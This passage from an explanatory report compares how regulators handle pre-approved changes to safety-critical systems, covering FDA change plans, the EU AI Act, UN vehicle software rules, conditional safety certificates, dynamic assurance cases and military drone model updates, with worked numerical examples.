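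The FDA has drafted separate guidance on change plans for devices in general, including those like Control-IQ whose rules do not come from machine learning. A pump maker might use such a plan to add compatible sensors, with limits on how often their readings may be wrong or late. It could also propose lowering the 112.5 threshold, provided that users in a trial spent no more time below 70 than before. The FDA would probably examine this proposal much more closely, because it would change a safety limit that protects every user.

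### What makers may change alone in Europe and on the road

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a maker substantially modifies a high-risk system. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if the maker determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. However, the Act does not specify how detailed the description of these changes must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. A description such as "the model will improve with use" is presumably too vague.

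The Act's original timetable applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Article 43(4) does not apply directly to certified drones, because the Act covers them through aviation law. The EU is also considering change plans in its medical device law (*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*). In August 2026, an international forum of medical device regulators finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans (RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

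In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, an authority audits a road vehicle maker's system for managing software updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the maker must determine and record whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval. If it does, the maker must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one; otherwise, the maker can release the update without going back to the authority.

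A lorry maker could therefore change the navigation map's colours by itself, but not the software that controls the approved braking system. The regulation also requires that a vehicle can return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, if an update fails. A rule like that addresses the kind of failed installation that wiped the A400M's engine data.

A separate UN regulation covers automated driving systems. A UN working group approved the text in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote that June. The regulation combines a safety case, an audit of the maker's safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring in service. Under the usual procedure for UN vehicle regulations, the maker notifies the authority of changes to the approved type, and the authority decides whether the changes need new tests.

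| Rule | What the maker may change alone | What must go back to an authority |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Listed changes that pass the agreed tests | Unlisted significant changes, and listed ones made or tested differently |
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | Changes to a learning system that it determined and documented at the first assessment | Other changes that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose |
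| UN Regulation 156 | Software that does not affect the type approval | Software that does |
| UN automated driving regulation | Software outside the approved driving system | Changes to the approved driving system |

Only the FDA's plans and the AI Act's exception allow significant changes without a new approval. Regulation 156 mainly ensures that the maker sorts its updates correctly and installs them safely. If a similar rule covered the survey drone, the maker could update the photo archive without asking the authority but would need its approval for every retrained wire detector.

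### Revising where and how a system may be used

A change plan lets the product change while its intended use stays the same. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that authorities also revise the permitted uses as evidence arrives. Authorities would approve pairs of a use and a context, such as delivering parcels in a suburb, then add or remove pairs.

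Their example is a delivery drone that must land at once if it loses its radio link. A delivery robot drives around below, and the drone might land on it. Concrete buildings block radio signals, so the danger is greater in a city than in a suburb. Suppose each flight has 20 stages, and the drone has a 0.1% chance of losing its link on each stage in a suburb and a 2% chance in a city. If the robot is underneath in one landing out of 50, then the chance of hitting it is

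- (1 − 0.999²⁰)/50, or about one in 2,500 flights, in the suburb
- (1 − 0.98²⁰)/50, or about one in 150 flights, in the city.

An authority that tolerates one in 1,000 would permit only suburban deliveries. The designer could then have the drone land on flat roofs, where there are no robots, and apply again for the city.

Testing has three stages. Engineers first check the design in the laboratory and build a mathematical model of it. Next, they put the system in difficult real conditions under close control, for instance in an industrial park, to find out where it fails. Finally, they let it work in its permitted contexts and monitor it, reducing supervision as they learn more. Unexpected results can send the system back to an earlier stage. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this to FDA drug approval, which starts with limited uses under careful oversight.

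California made a similar revision when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways but not from city streets. An authority can narrow a permission without waiting for new software, but it has to learn of the problem first. A certificate that the authority can narrow at any time is also worth less to a customer. For example, a power company may hesitate to buy 30 drones if it could lose permission to fly them near villages next year.

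### A certificate that the machine checks

Some conditions change too quickly for an authority to follow. In *Towards the Adoption of Model-based Engineering for the Development of Safety-critical Systems* (2021), Siemens engineers Zeller, Ratiu and Höfig point out that ordinary safety analysis requires engineers to know a system's configurations beforehand. If a machine can gain new functions or connect to other machines during use, the possible configurations may be endless. They therefore want machines to assess new configurations automatically as they arise.

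Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, are one way to approve changes before they are made. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed them at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany for machines that connect to one another, such as a tractor and a baler from different makers. Engineers write the certificate in advance as a set of guarantees, each with conditions. During operation, the machine checks the conditions to determine which guarantees hold. A certificate for the survey drone might read as follows.

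The drone may fly 8 m from live wires if the laser scanner guarantees the distance to the wire to within 1 m, the drone's measured braking is at least 3 m/s², and its speed is limited to 5 m/s. If it doesn't meet all of these conditions, it may fly 15 m from live wires, provided its position is accurate to within 4 m, its measured braking is at least 2 m/s², and its speed is limited to 5 m/s. If it doesn't meet either set of conditions, it must leave the line and land.

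By the stopping formula, the drone needs 6.7 m to stop from 5 m/s if it brakes at 3 m/s². With an error of 1 m, it still stops before reaching a wire 8 m away. With the weaker braking it needs 8.75 m, and an error of 4 m brings the total to 12.75 m, which is safe at 15 m.

The scanner may come from another company and have its own certificate. Suppose that certificate guarantees the scanner's accuracy only above −10 °C. In colder weather the guarantee would no longer apply, and the drone would have to stay 15 m away. Neither maker needs to have tested the other's product in the cold, as long as both certificates are correct and use the same definitions of distance and accuracy.

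People have already assessed the rule and the evidence behind it, so the drone isn't certifying itself. It only checks which part of the rule applies, though it could get this wrong if a faulty scanner reported that it was accurate. Switching between guarantees also takes time. If the scanner fails while the drone is 8 m from a wire, the drone needs at least 1.4 seconds at 5 m/s to move out to 15 m. The rule would need a margin for that time, or a warning before the scanner's guarantee ends.

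### An argument completed during operation

A dynamic assurance case is a safety argument updated with evidence from operation. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) present a method for this in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*. Engineers write most of the argument before delivery and leave gaps for evidence about configurations the software will choose later. Each time the software reconfigures the system, it verifies the new configuration and fills in the gaps.

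One test used software for an underwater vehicle that measures the sea. The vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 m, and its sensors may use at most 120 joules over that distance. It can change its speed and switch sensors on or off. For example, a sensor that takes five measurements a second, 90% of them accurate, gives 22.5 accurate measurements per 10 m at 2 m/s. If a fault slows the sensor to four a second, it gives only 18. The vehicle could slow to 1.8 m/s, which raises the number to 20 if the accuracy stays the same, or switch on another sensor.

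If the software cannot find a valid configuration within two seconds, the vehicle must stop. Stopping suits a vehicle collecting data underwater, but a survey drone would need a fallback that works in the air.

Calinescu and colleagues assume that the underlying vehicle and its requirements are already correct, so their method covers only the adaptation. They tested it on this vehicle and a currency-trading system as proofs of concept. An assessor would also have to trust the software that writes the evidence. Zheng and colleagues want the contracts around learned components to evolve as evidence comes in from operation, with a record of every version. They still list certification over a system's whole life as a research challenge.

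### Objections to approving changes in advance

Plans cover only changes that someone has foreseen. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises this objection to change plans for medical AI, because makers of innovative devices often cannot predict what they will need to change. A plan can be broader if it defines a class of changes by a specification. In one of the FDA's examples, software that examines skin lesions may run on any phone or tablet whose camera meets a minimum standard, including models that did not exist when the agency approved the plan. But a heat-sensing camera falls outside the plan, because nobody designed tests for its images. A broader class also needs broader tests, which limits how much a maker can gain this way.

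Another objection is that makers judge their own changes. Fixing the limits in advance prevents a maker from lowering them after a bad result, and regulators can inspect the records. But a maker could still keep testing new models until one passes. Suppose an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the maker tests ten such models on fresh data and installs the first that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The FDA allows a repeat test when an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the planned change, which is reasonable, but a maker could wrongly blame a failure on something else. An authority could require makers to report every attempt, or have an independent laboratory keep the test data and run the tests.

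In defence, the data may be secret or scarce. An army may not want to show the maker where it flies or what its cameras can see. It could keep the test pictures, run each new model on them and tell the maker only whether the model passed. The maker would find it harder to correct a failure it could not see, so the army might release a few examples that are not sensitive.

Scarce data is harder to deal with than secrecy. In the first days after an enemy introduces new camouflage nets, an army might have only 100 pictures of vehicles under them. That is too few to show a small difference in accuracy but enough to show a large one. If the old model finds 30 of the 100 vehicles and the new one finds 80, the new model is clearly better at this task, even though its true detection rate could be from about 72% to 88%.

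### What a military change plan would need

The army can build most of its tests before it needs them. It can collect thousands of pictures of familiar vehicles in peacetime and keep them in reserve to check that retraining has not harmed the model's performance on them. Only the pictures of the new camouflage have to come from the field. A plan could therefore set a strict limit on any loss of performance on familiar vehicles and require a large improvement on new ones. The tests should also include civilian objects that the new model might confuse with military ones. For example, a model that has learned to find tanks under nets may mistake a tractor under a tarpaulin for a tank.

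Unlike most hospital patients, an enemy will try to mislead the software. Once enemy troops realise that an army retrains its model on pictures from the front, they can park old lorries under the new nets to mistrain it. The plan would need a way to confirm what was under each net, perhaps with a second sensor or a patrol, and to reject unconfirmed pictures.

The work must also fit into the 72 hours that West and colleagues allow for an update. The army might spend 24 hours confirming and labelling pictures, 12 retraining the model, 12 testing it and 24 flying it on a few drones before sending it to the rest. That leaves no time to find an assessor or argue about limits, so the plan must name who runs the tests and who can approve installation, with deputies for each. Every drone should keep the previous version so the unit can return to it within minutes.

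Troops will sometimes badly need an update that does not meet the plan's limits. Under the British system, a duty holder could still accept the risk, but this would be a separate, time-limited decision. If the unit recorded the update as an ordinary one under the plan, later versions might be compared with a version that had never met the limits.

The plan would also have to state which changes it excludes. It could cover recognising a familiar tank under a new camouflage net, but it should not cover adding a new class of target. Under the Pentagon's rules, such an addition to an autonomous weapon could require another senior review. For an American drone, the government might treat its acceptance of the plan as approval of the updates listed there, provided the supplier reported each one. The route planner and the flight controller would need separate plans, because testing image recognition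 does not show whether a drone will clear a hill.
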